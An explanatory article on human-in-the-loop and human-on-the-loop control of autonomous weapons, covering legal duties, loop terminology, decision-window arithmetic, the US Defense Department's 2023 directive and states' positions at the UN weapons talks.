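# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of autonomous weapons, and what reliability evidence shows about them

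## How a weapon comes to be fired, and where people take part

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones, such as naval mines that explode when a hull touches them, for more than a century. The automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles also fit the definition. Engineers now design such weapons for more kinds of targets and places, which has intensified an old debate about what people should still do in an attack. A human-in-the-loop weapon must wait for a person to approve each attack, while a human-on-the-loop weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

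The definition of an autonomous weapon used here follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings match a stored description called a target profile. The profile describes a class of object, such as a type of military vehicle, so the person who switches the weapon on chooses a class, a place and a period but does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when.

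### The steps of an attack

Military planners divide an attack into steps. The United States Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different division, illustrated here with an air-defence battery guarding an airfield, makes it easier to see where people take part.

The battery's radar first detects an object and tracks it, which gives its position, height and speed but not its identity. The crew or the computer then judges whether it is a bomber, a missile, an airliner or a friendly aircraft, based on its speed, its course and whether it answers a coded radio challenge. This evidence can mislead. If the system mistakes an airliner for a bomber (a false alarm), every later step can work correctly and the missile will still kill the wrong people.

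Selection means picking which of the objects that look hostile to engage, and usually which launcher to use. The decision to attack is a separate step. A crew can have a target selected and tracked and still hold fire, perhaps because the aircraft has turned away or because the wreckage would fall on a town. Firing comes next, followed by guidance, in which the missile steers by its own sensor or by instructions from the ground. With some weapons, a person can still call off the attack during guidance. Last, somebody has to assess whether the missile hit and what else it hit, and decide whether to fire again.

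That order suits a crew who know what they are shooting at before they shoot. With an autonomous weapon, a commander first decides to activate it in some area for some length of time, and the weapon then detects, identifies and selects targets. In the ICRC's view, each engagement is an attack that begins at activation, because the weapon needs no human action after that. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, the commander has to judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is much harder than judging one strike on one object in view, and it gets harder as the area and duration increase.

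### What machines already do

Air defence was automated gradually. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), describes how gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear and put up a "curtain of steel". The decision to fire was simple because crews shot at any aircraft that threatened them. From the mid-1950s, forces faced long-range bombers and relied on expensive missiles. They could afford only one or two missiles for each attacker, so they had to match launchers to targets. A command system called Missile Minder took over some of this matching by recommending which unit should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, put decision-making logic into the weapon itself. Patriot crews can work in a semi-automatic mode or switch to an automatic one, in which the system engages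 ballistic missiles while the operators monitor it. Hawley and colleagues think this automation cannot be reversed, because attackers now approach too fast, and the air situation is too complicated, for people to manage unaided.

Ships' close-defence guns, and the active protection systems that armoured vehicles carry against rockets and missiles, can go through the same steps at shorter range and in even less time. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes in its guidance on military AI that air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software.

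Other weapons automate a different part of the sequence. A homing missile guides itself by following the heat or radar reflection of a target that a person usually chose before launch. A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives on it. With some types an operator selects the target, while others can select it themselves. Target-recommendation software automates the early steps by sifting surveillance data and proposing things or people to attack, but it does not fire. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Frequently asked questions*, lists Gaza and Ukraine among the conflicts where forces use such systems.

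A weapon can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another, so calling it "autonomous" tells you very little unless you say in what respect. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with its motion detectors, but it is fixed in place and does not trigger by itself.

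Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. A drone that flies itself to the battlefield doesn't meet the definition if a person picks what it attacks, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already defined. Target-recommendation software is also excluded as long as a person makes the decision. The definition is workable, but the distinction can be small in practice. An operator who approves everything the software proposes will strike much the same targets as a machine with no operator, yet only the machine with no operator counts as an autonomous weapon.

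According to the ICRC, forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in position. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, so human-on-the-loop control is the normal arrangement. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards offensive loitering munitions, swarms and AI in targeting, all of which loosen the limits on where forces use autonomous weapons and against what.

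### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has rules for anyone who attacks, and three of them run through the whole debate.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The difficulty for a machine depends on the target. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's. But soldiers requisition ordinary utility trucks, and the ICRC points out that a weapon with a target profile for those trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

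Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An enemy radar is a military objective, but if it stands beside a school, destroying it at noon may be unlawful while destroying it at midnight may not be, even though the weapon would recognise the radar equally well at both times.

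Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing less harmful means, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. A commander who learns that a column of vehicles is carrying refugees must cancel the strike if there is still time. The ICRC adds that this duty may require a force to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, rather than one that attacks too fast to interrupt, if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

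These duties bind the parties to a conflict, meaning states and armed groups, and through them the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not the weapon. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but it reads the law as requiring people to determine whether an attack is lawful and to answer for that determination. It objects to saying that an autonomous weapon "decides", because a person always makes the decision to launch it. The ICRC interprets the law but also advocates a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It accepts that states disagree about how much of this existing law already requires.

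A weapon that its users cannot reliably direct at a military objective is unlawful, even if a person supervises it. For weapons that pass that test, the ICRC says the risk of striking the wrong target depends on how reliable the weapon is in the particular circumstances and how predictable its effects are. It also thinks these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack, spoof and deceive them. Even when a weapon can easily recognise its target, as with the radar beside the school, someone still has to weigh the expected harm to the children against the military advantage.

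### Where the loop comes from

The term "loop" is older than the weapons debate and in control engineering means a circuit of measurement and correction. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off, and reads the temperature again. A person can be part of such a circuit. In the air-defence loop that Hawley and colleagues describe, displays show the crew the state of their equipment and of the sky. The crew interpret this, decide what to do and work the controls, and the displays then show what has changed.

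In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary and finds it used in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. Pedelty sorted closed-loop control systems by whether they contained a human. The vocabulary described how the parts of a system connected and did not address whether the human was thinking hard, or at all.

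This picture became more complicated during the career of Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who spent decades studying how operators and machines work together. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and controls, then on models of the whole loop including the operator, and finally on computers that helped to make the operator's decisions and carry them out. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), from the last phase, examines how an operator's control over remotely operated underwater vehicles varies with the degree of automation. The operator of such a system has what engineers call supervisory control, which means that the computer steers from moment to moment while the person sets it tasks, watches, and takes over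 when necessary.

Sheridan also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, and Hawley and colleagues reproduce a 1992 version of it. At the first level the computer gives no help, and at the tenth it does everything and ignores the operator. The weapons debate is largely about two levels in the middle. At level five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. Sheridan warned that nearly every real system is somewhere between manual and automatic, though laymen tend to think of control as one or the other. A system can also move along the scale, as Patriot does when its crew change modes.

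By 2009 the US Air Force was using the newer phrase "man on the loop" for this supervisory role in its plan for unmanned aircraft. Its planners predicted that people would increasingly monitor the execution of certain decisions instead of sitting inside the loop. By then "the loop" had also come to mean something different, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the fighter pilot John Boyd made famous in military circles. The planners expected computers to shorten that cycle to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. They also wrote that political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions.

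Three years later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons into three classes: human in the loop, where the weapon delivers force only on a human command; human on the loop, where an operator oversees the weapon and can override it; and human out of the loop, where the weapon acts without human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these terms to those in a US Defense Department directive, which calls the middle class "human-supervised" weapons. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is officially on the loop but their supervision is so limited that they might as well be absent.

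DiNapoli raises the same doubt about all the "loop" terms, because a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on it if the loop means keeping a distance from the car in front. The terms also set no standard for what the person does. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an American gun system against rockets, artillery and mortar shells. It detects and tracks a shell by itself, an operator certifies the target, and the gun fires hundreds of rounds. The operator is in the loop by any ordinary definition, but a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, near the limit of human reaction speed.

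A quick button press may be enough to approve firing at an incoming mortar shell, since nobody is inside it and there is little to weigh. The same quick press would mean something different if the target were a truck, which may have people inside. Whether an operator is in the loop or on it does not establish when that person is really judging the attack. It is also not obvious how the machine's record bears on this, because a long run of correct identifications could be a good reason to give the operator less to do, and could equally be why the operator has stopped looking.

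## Approval before firing and veto during firing: the two designs

The two designs differ in what the weapon does if its operator does nothing. A human-in-the-loop weapon does not fire, because it needs approval for each attack, while a human-on-the-loop weapon fires, because it needs only the absence of a veto. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from a Washington think tank, says that the machine has to "stop and wait" with a person in the loop and "will not wait" with a person on the loop.

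An attentive operator with plenty of time would get the same result from either design. Under the veto design, they would let through any attack they would have approved and stop any they would have refused. The results differ when the operator is slow, unsure, distracted or cut off from the weapon.

The operator also sees different things on the screen in the two designs. An in-the-loop system shows a possible target and the evidence for it, then waits for the operator to approve or reject the attack. An on-the-loop operator watches engagements that are under way or about to begin, often several at once, and has to notice if one is wrong, even though the system may not flag it.

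The decision window is the time between when a person can first assess an engagement and the last moment it can be changed. With a human in the loop, the window closes when firing would no longer help, for instance because an incoming missile is about to hit the ship. With a human on the loop, it closes when the weapon fires, or later if the operator can call off the attack in flight. A faster machine therefore gives its supervisor less time, unless engineers build in a pause, as at level six of Sheridan's scale, where the computer allows a limited time for a veto.

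If the operator doesn't respond, a human-in-the-loop weapon holds fire and may miss a real threat, while a human-on-the-loop weapon goes ahead and may attack the wrong target. Which error is worse depends on the mission. A ship's crew that misses an incoming missile may die within seconds, whereas a drone operator who passes up a suspicious truck can often look again an hour later. An in-the-loop operator who does respond can also make a mistake, such as approving an attack on an airliner. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it, makes that more likely.

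### Which decision the loop contains

An essay in Providence uses the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, to show why these labels are ambiguous. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The same shot has a human in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to fire, but not if it means the steering.

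Official and semi-official definitions disagree on what counts as "in the loop". *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, defines it as human input at every stage. A homing missile no longer meets that definition once it leaves the aircraft, and the card uses one such missile, the AMRAAM, as an example of the ambiguity. The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) counts guided munitions as human in the loop as long as a person selected the target.

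The United States calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets an operator has selected, and "operator-supervised" if it selects targets itself while an operator can step in. These terms roughly match "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how advanced the technology is. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and need no person once they are on, but their tasks carry very different risks.

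The decision to attack a particular target matters most in this debate. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, therefore counts as human-in-the-loop because the pilot chooses its target, even though the pilot can't recall it after launch.

### From a homing missile to a patrol area

That verdict depends on both how the missile works and how the pilot uses it. At long range the pilot never sees the other aircraft and relies on radar data, its height and speed, and whether it answers an identification signal. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch, while others lock on afterwards and, as Scharre and Horowitz explain, carry no data about the specific aircraft. These attack whatever their seeker finds that fits their parameters, so the pilot has to fire so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on.

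American policy classifies this arrangement as semi-autonomous. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, reprinted with notes in Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), calls for procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds only what the operator selected. Such procedures cannot guarantee that result. The pilot's approval covers what the missile hits only if the pilot has correctly predicted what the seeker will find. If a different aircraft strays into view, the missile may attack something that nobody approved.

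A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* raises a different problem with missiles that home on enemy radars. The pilot fires believing that a radar is a legitimate target, and nobody supervises the missile after that. If the radar is on the roof of a school or hospital, the missile hits the object the pilot chose, but the attack may still be unlawful because the pilot didn't know what was underneath.

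How far a weapon searches greatly affects how closely a person can choose its target before firing. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres before it began listening for a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, so it had little chance of finding another. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on any radar that meets its criteria. The Dutch council classes the Harpy as human out of the loop because the person who launches it approves the patrol area but no individual radar, and nobody can stop the attack once the weapon is active. If somebody could watch each attack and stop it, the same patrol would be human on the loop.

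Britain's Brimstone missile is harder to classify. According to Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, an aircraft can fire a salvo of them into a defined area, where they pick their own targets. There is no agreed size of area at which choosing a place stops being a way of choosing a target. Choosing the area nearly amounts to choosing the targets if the only vehicles for miles around are the tanks the pilot wants to hit, but it plainly doesn't if the area contains a road junction.

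### One approval for several targets

A pilot facing a formation of enemy aircraft might fire several missiles after a single decision. American policy allows this for semi-autonomous weapons if the operator has selected a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. Scharre, who led the team that drafted the original directive in 2012, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 version.

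Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) tests the definition with an imagined operation. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. In the article's view, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original order.

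Whether the brigade's approval to attack those tanks still holds should depend on what the drones can recognise. If they can pick out the same vehicles again, the approval could still cover them. If they can only recognise tanks in general, they are now selecting from a class and may attack a tank that arrived later and that no one has considered. The American directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended to either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. That rule would help here only if somebody set "the formation is still together" as one of the limits and the software can detect when the formation has broken up.

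Saxton similarly argues that, for swarms in general, approving a plan before it runs differs from choosing each target as it appears. An operator could truthfully say they approved forty attacks without having considered any of them individually.

### When the radio link fails

An operator who approves a target may be unable to cancel the strike if the link to the weapon then fails. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which an operator mostly piloted by hand but which could pursue a selected target even after losing its connection. This is still human-in-the-loop control, since a person approved the target. But if the target turns out to be a truck full of refugees after the connection is lost, the operator cannot carry out the duty to cancel the strike. The risk grows with the delay between approval and impact, which Scharre and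 Horowitz put at up to several hours for some cruise missiles.

If the link fails before the operator has approved anything, a drone with a person in the loop has to hold its fire. A drone with a person on the loop keeps selecting and attacking targets, and because nobody can now stop it, it has become a human-out-of-the-loop weapon. Engineers can prevent this by programming it to stop attacking when the signal drops. The weapon receives no command whether the link is jammed or the operator is inattentive, so the default that the engineers chose determines whether an enemy's jamming makes the drone useless or leaves it attacking without supervision.

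### Changing from approval to automatic

Many air-defence weapons can work with either approval before firing or veto during firing. The Phalanx, for example, is a rapid-firing gun that defends ships. The ChinaTalk speaker says that if too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. Patriot crews can make a similar change. The hardware stays the same, so it makes more sense to apply the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" to the mode than to the weapon.

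Procedures can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than its engineering allows. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each target. By that account, the force using the Altius has put a person in the loop, and a change of orders could remove that person without any change to the hardware.

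Switching to automatic mode is therefore an important human decision. A crew that does so accepts in advance every engagement the weapon starts, unless someone vetoes it or turns the mode off. Crews are also likely to switch when the sky is most crowded and they are least able to check what the weapon is shooting at.

### How many engagements one person can oversee

Some simple arithmetic shows when a person can oversee a group of engagements at all. If one operator reviews *N* engagements one after another, each review takes *t* seconds, and the decision window lasts *W* seconds, the operator can review all of them only if

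*N* × *t* ≤ *W*.

In a hypothetical case, a radar shows four tracks at the same moment, and the operator has 40 seconds to decide on all of them. A proper review takes 15 seconds per track, so the operator can finish only two in time. A human-in-the-loop weapon would leave the other two tracks unengaged, whereas a human-on-the-loop weapon would attack them without review.

Suppose that three of the four tracks are missiles and the fourth is a friendly aircraft that the weapon has mistaken for one. The operator has time to review only two tracks, picks them at random, and judges both correctly. With the operator on the loop, the weapon engages all three missiles, but it also attacks the friendly aircraft in the half of such raids where nobody reviewed that track. With the operator in the loop, the weapon never attacks the friendly aircraft, but an average of one and a half missiles per raid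 go unengaged.

The two designs call for operators to review tracks in opposite orders. In the loop, the system won't attack a track until the operator approves it, so the operator should start with the tracks most likely to be missiles. On the loop, the system attacks any track the operator doesn't veto, so the operator should start with those most likely to be mistaken targets. A crew that switches from approval to automatic fire during a raid would have to reverse its review order at the same moment.

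A second operator solves the problem if the two can divide the tracks without conferring, since each then needs only 30 seconds. Controlling the weapon remotely makes the problem worse. If network delays use up 12 of the 40 seconds, the remaining 28 allow only one review. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists such delays among the added risks of remote supervision, along with the time people take to think and the information that never reaches them. In a continuous attack, a backlog builds up. If a new track arrives every 10 seconds and each review takes 15, six tracks arrive each minute and the operator reviews only four.

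Some threats leave too little time for human review. Saxton puts the time available against a sea-skimming missile at two or three seconds, too short for even one 15-second review.

The condition is only a minimum, and meeting it by shortening the review doesn't ensure that the operator exercises judgement. At 10 seconds each, all four tracks fit exactly into the window, but the operator could approve all four without judging any of them. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation's statement at the UN talks that an operator who reflexively approves whatever strikes a machine recommends exercises little judgement, if any.

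### What speaks for each design

The argument for approval is that the weapon does not fire until someone says yes, even if the operator is confused, the link drops or the software proposes something absurd. The approver can also take account of things that planners could not have known the day before. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, argued that because the law requires a judgement of proportionality, the last person in the chain that delivers the weapon should weigh the situation once more before the attack. The United States has committed itself to this design for nuclear weapons, where a strike that went ahead because someone failed to object in time would be catastrophic. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end their use.

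The argument for veto control is speed. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons with veto control, for use against attacks that leave no time to approve each shot. Requiring approval against such attacks would often leave the crew undefended. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's air defences, told a US Senate committee that the armed forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide at "the speed of relevance". He wanted people to keep making the key ethical and moral decisions.

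*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that current drone operations need too many people to be a good basis for using drones in very large numbers. In Ukraine, it can take three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Most of these drones also need a continuous link to an operator and become useless once jamming or terrain cuts it. CSIS wants forces to move people from the front to remote stations, and eventually into an on-the-loop role.

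The argument from speed is convincing for the defensive weapons it was first made about. Scharre and Horowitz found that, as of 2015, forces used these weapons only to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and the crew were close enough to shut the weapons down by hand. A force that seeks out targets can usually choose when to strike more freely, so it has less reason to give an operator only three seconds to decide.

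Jamming is a weak argument for putting people on the loop, though, because a supervisor who can't reach the drone can't veto anything. Without a link, the drone either holds its fire or attacks with nobody able to stop it. Anyone who wants drones to keep selecting targets through jamming is asking for human-out-of-the-loop weapons and should have to defend those.

A veto also offers limited protection even when the link works. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors may be too late to prevent a wrongful engagement and able only to shut the system down before the next one. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that people can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so some damage may occur first. Scharre points out that the 2023 directive also dropped an earlier requirement that certain supervised defensive weapons be located with their crews.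 Those crews may now have to send the stop command over a network, which adds delay.

### Decisions made before the operator sits down

Critics of the loop image say it draws attention to the last person in the process and away from what others decided earlier. The Dutch council distinguishes a "narrow loop", in which the weapon selects and engages a target, from a "wider loop" that includes planning. People in the wider loop choose the type of target, the area and the duration, and decide whether to use the weapon at all. Like the ICRC, the council places the real decision to use force at the moment of activation. It adds that the commander must know at that point, among other things, how likely the system is to misread its sensors. Firlej and Taeihagh similarly distinguish direct control, which concerns whether an operator can override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from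 design and testing that give people grounds to trust it.

DiNapoli's main example is the August 2017 collision near Singapore in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced any consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

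*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) concludes that lawmakers should regulate the combined system of people and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, reaches a similar view. It finds that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control and warns against making that person a scapegoat. The problem can be even harder to see with command software. CSIS argues that the programs that combine sensor data and assign drones to tasks increasingly determine the target. A pilot who approves every strike may still be working through a list that software compiled.

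The timing example supports the critics' point, because by the time the four tracks appear, the operator has no control over whether 40 seconds will be enough. Engineers chose the radar's range, which largely determines the length of the decision window. The screen's designers affect how long a review takes, planners decide how many operators are on duty, and the enemy chooses the number of missiles.

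None of this makes the last decision unnecessary. The GroenLinks party objected to the Dutch government's response to the 2015 advice, arguing that the government was wrong to settle for control in the wider loop, according to the official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen. The objection has merit, because a planner who defines an area and a target type in the morning cannot know that a bus will break down there in the afternoon. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (2021) later made specific proposals for human control at the various stages of the decision, and named this as a key difference from its earlier advice.

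## What national policies and the UN talks require

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The rewritten text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to be in the loop or on it. The same standard applies to a missile that a pilot aims at one aircraft and to a drone that searches for its own targets.

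### What the American directive asks of people

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. It counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so the American term "autonomous weapon" covers both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop control. Weapons whose operators select the targets are classified separately, as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or mines.

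The directive does not define "appropriate", but one passage suggests that the word can be read broadly. Before an autonomous weapon enters development, officials must check that its design lets people exercise judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Because this includes planning, a commander who chooses the type of target, the area and the hours of a patrol may be exercising all the judgement the policy requires, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. Officials could also read the directive more strictly and decide that, for a particular weapon, only approval of each target is appropriate.

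There is a decent reason to leave the standard open. The human control needed for a drone that hunts trucks on a road with civilian traffic would make a ship's gun too slow to stop a missile three seconds away, so a single rule would be either too strict for the gun or far too loose for the drone. But an open standard is hard to fail. An officer who thinks a proposed weapon leaves people too little to do can object, but can't cite a specific requirement in the directive that the design violates.

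The US government has a plainer rule for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop", which is a specific design requirement. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and makes no equivalent commitment to keep a human in the loop for conventional attacks.

The directive is more specific about equipment. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but a clear display doesn't help much if the operator has no time to read it, and the directive sets no minimum time for making a decision.

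Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". This makes little practical difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A similar wording change caused more trouble at the UN.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The Pentagon's main check on autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon in the first review. In the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgement, that lawyers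 have reviewed the weapon, and that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions. A later version needs a new review if its algorithm, set of targets or operating environment is substantially different.

The directive does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. Weapons that select people as targets are not exempt from its review, but they could pass it.

Many weapons never go before these officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend occupied bases or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, or if they defend deployed drones. In both cases the weapon may select only "materiel" (equipment, not people). The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

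Under these rules, a gun like the Phalanx would need no senior review to defend its ship against missiles, even in automatic mode, and neither would a loitering munition whose operator picks every target. A munition that patrolled an area for radars, as the Israeli Harpy does, would need both approvals if American forces wanted to develop and field it, and so would a swarm that hunted for tanks in general. The exemption covers only the senior review, so exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement and go through testing.

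The exemptions have widened since 2012. The Department of Defense then exempted supervised weapons only when they defended "manned" installations and platforms, and the 2023 text adds uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version also required that semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms be designed not to start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen if the communications link failed. The 2023 text omits this rule. A drone built to select its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode and so loses the exemption, but three officials can now approve a design that the 2012 rule prohibited outright.

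Any of the reviewing officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". A waiver doesn't lift the general requirements for testing and human judgement, which are in other parts of the directive. But the directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Pentagon to publish them. Human Rights Watch urged the United States to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers. That seems a fair request, because much depends on the word "appropriate", and outsiders can learn what it means in practice only by seeing which weapons the officials have approved and which they have rejected.

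A directive is also easier to change than a law, since the Pentagon can rewrite it on its own. In 2026 the Pentagon put the definitions under review. The Just Security article that imagined a drone swarm chasing a scattered tank formation argued against overhauling them. It is unclear whether the review has produced a revised directive. A Senate bill, the US Congress' *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would write requirements for human judgement into law, and the Senate has referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

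### Testing without a pass mark

The directive covers testing in more detail than what people must do. Tests have to give confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Success in a test without opposition is therefore not enough, because a real enemy would jam the weapon, put out decoys and change tactics. The testing requirement applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon. It continues after fielding, when testers must check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more tests.

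Under the directive's definition, "failure" includes software errors, broken parts, human error, jamming, decoys, poor interaction between people and machines, and battlefield situations nobody anticipated. Suppose an air-defence radar measures an aircraft's course correctly but displays it so confusingly that the crew fire on a friendly pilot. The system has failed under this definition, but a manufacturer's figure for the radar's accuracy would not include the event.

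The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. Officials who approve development look for plans to establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figures for them. Its glossary explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not reducing the risk as far as possible by never firing.

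A sliding standard is reasonable because a gun that fires at a mortar shell that isn't there may only waste ammunition over an empty desert, while a drone that makes a similar mistake in a town may kill a family. Someone still has to set an acceptable error rate for each weapon, and the directive leaves that judgement to Pentagon officials. If testers had such a number, what they could do with it would depend on how many trials they could run and under what conditions.

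Reliability and human judgement are separate items on the officials' list, and the directive does not let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. A weapon with an excellent test record would still fail the review, at least on paper, if it left commanders no room to exercise judgement, and a closely supervised but untested weapon would also fail. But because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, officials could come to think that a weapon with a long clean record needs less judgement from its users, and the directive does not rule this out.

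### What other governments want

Other governments have set out their positions in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a minority can block a decision. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons, and a week later delegations gave their views on it at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-generated transcript of what they said.

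The United Kingdom called the report a significant milestone and wanted the work to continue within the convention, with legal, military and technical experts involved. It asked for a new mandate that could win broad support. It did not ask for a treaty or say what an operator or commander must do.

In a brief statement, China supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies under the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. It took no position on human control.

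Russia described human control as important for complying with international humanitarian law, but said that states themselves should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions because, in its view, existing law already applies in full.

Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of what the experts had agreed, and said states should read it with that in mind. It was willing to continue talks under any mandate the members chose, and considered the CCW the right forum for them.

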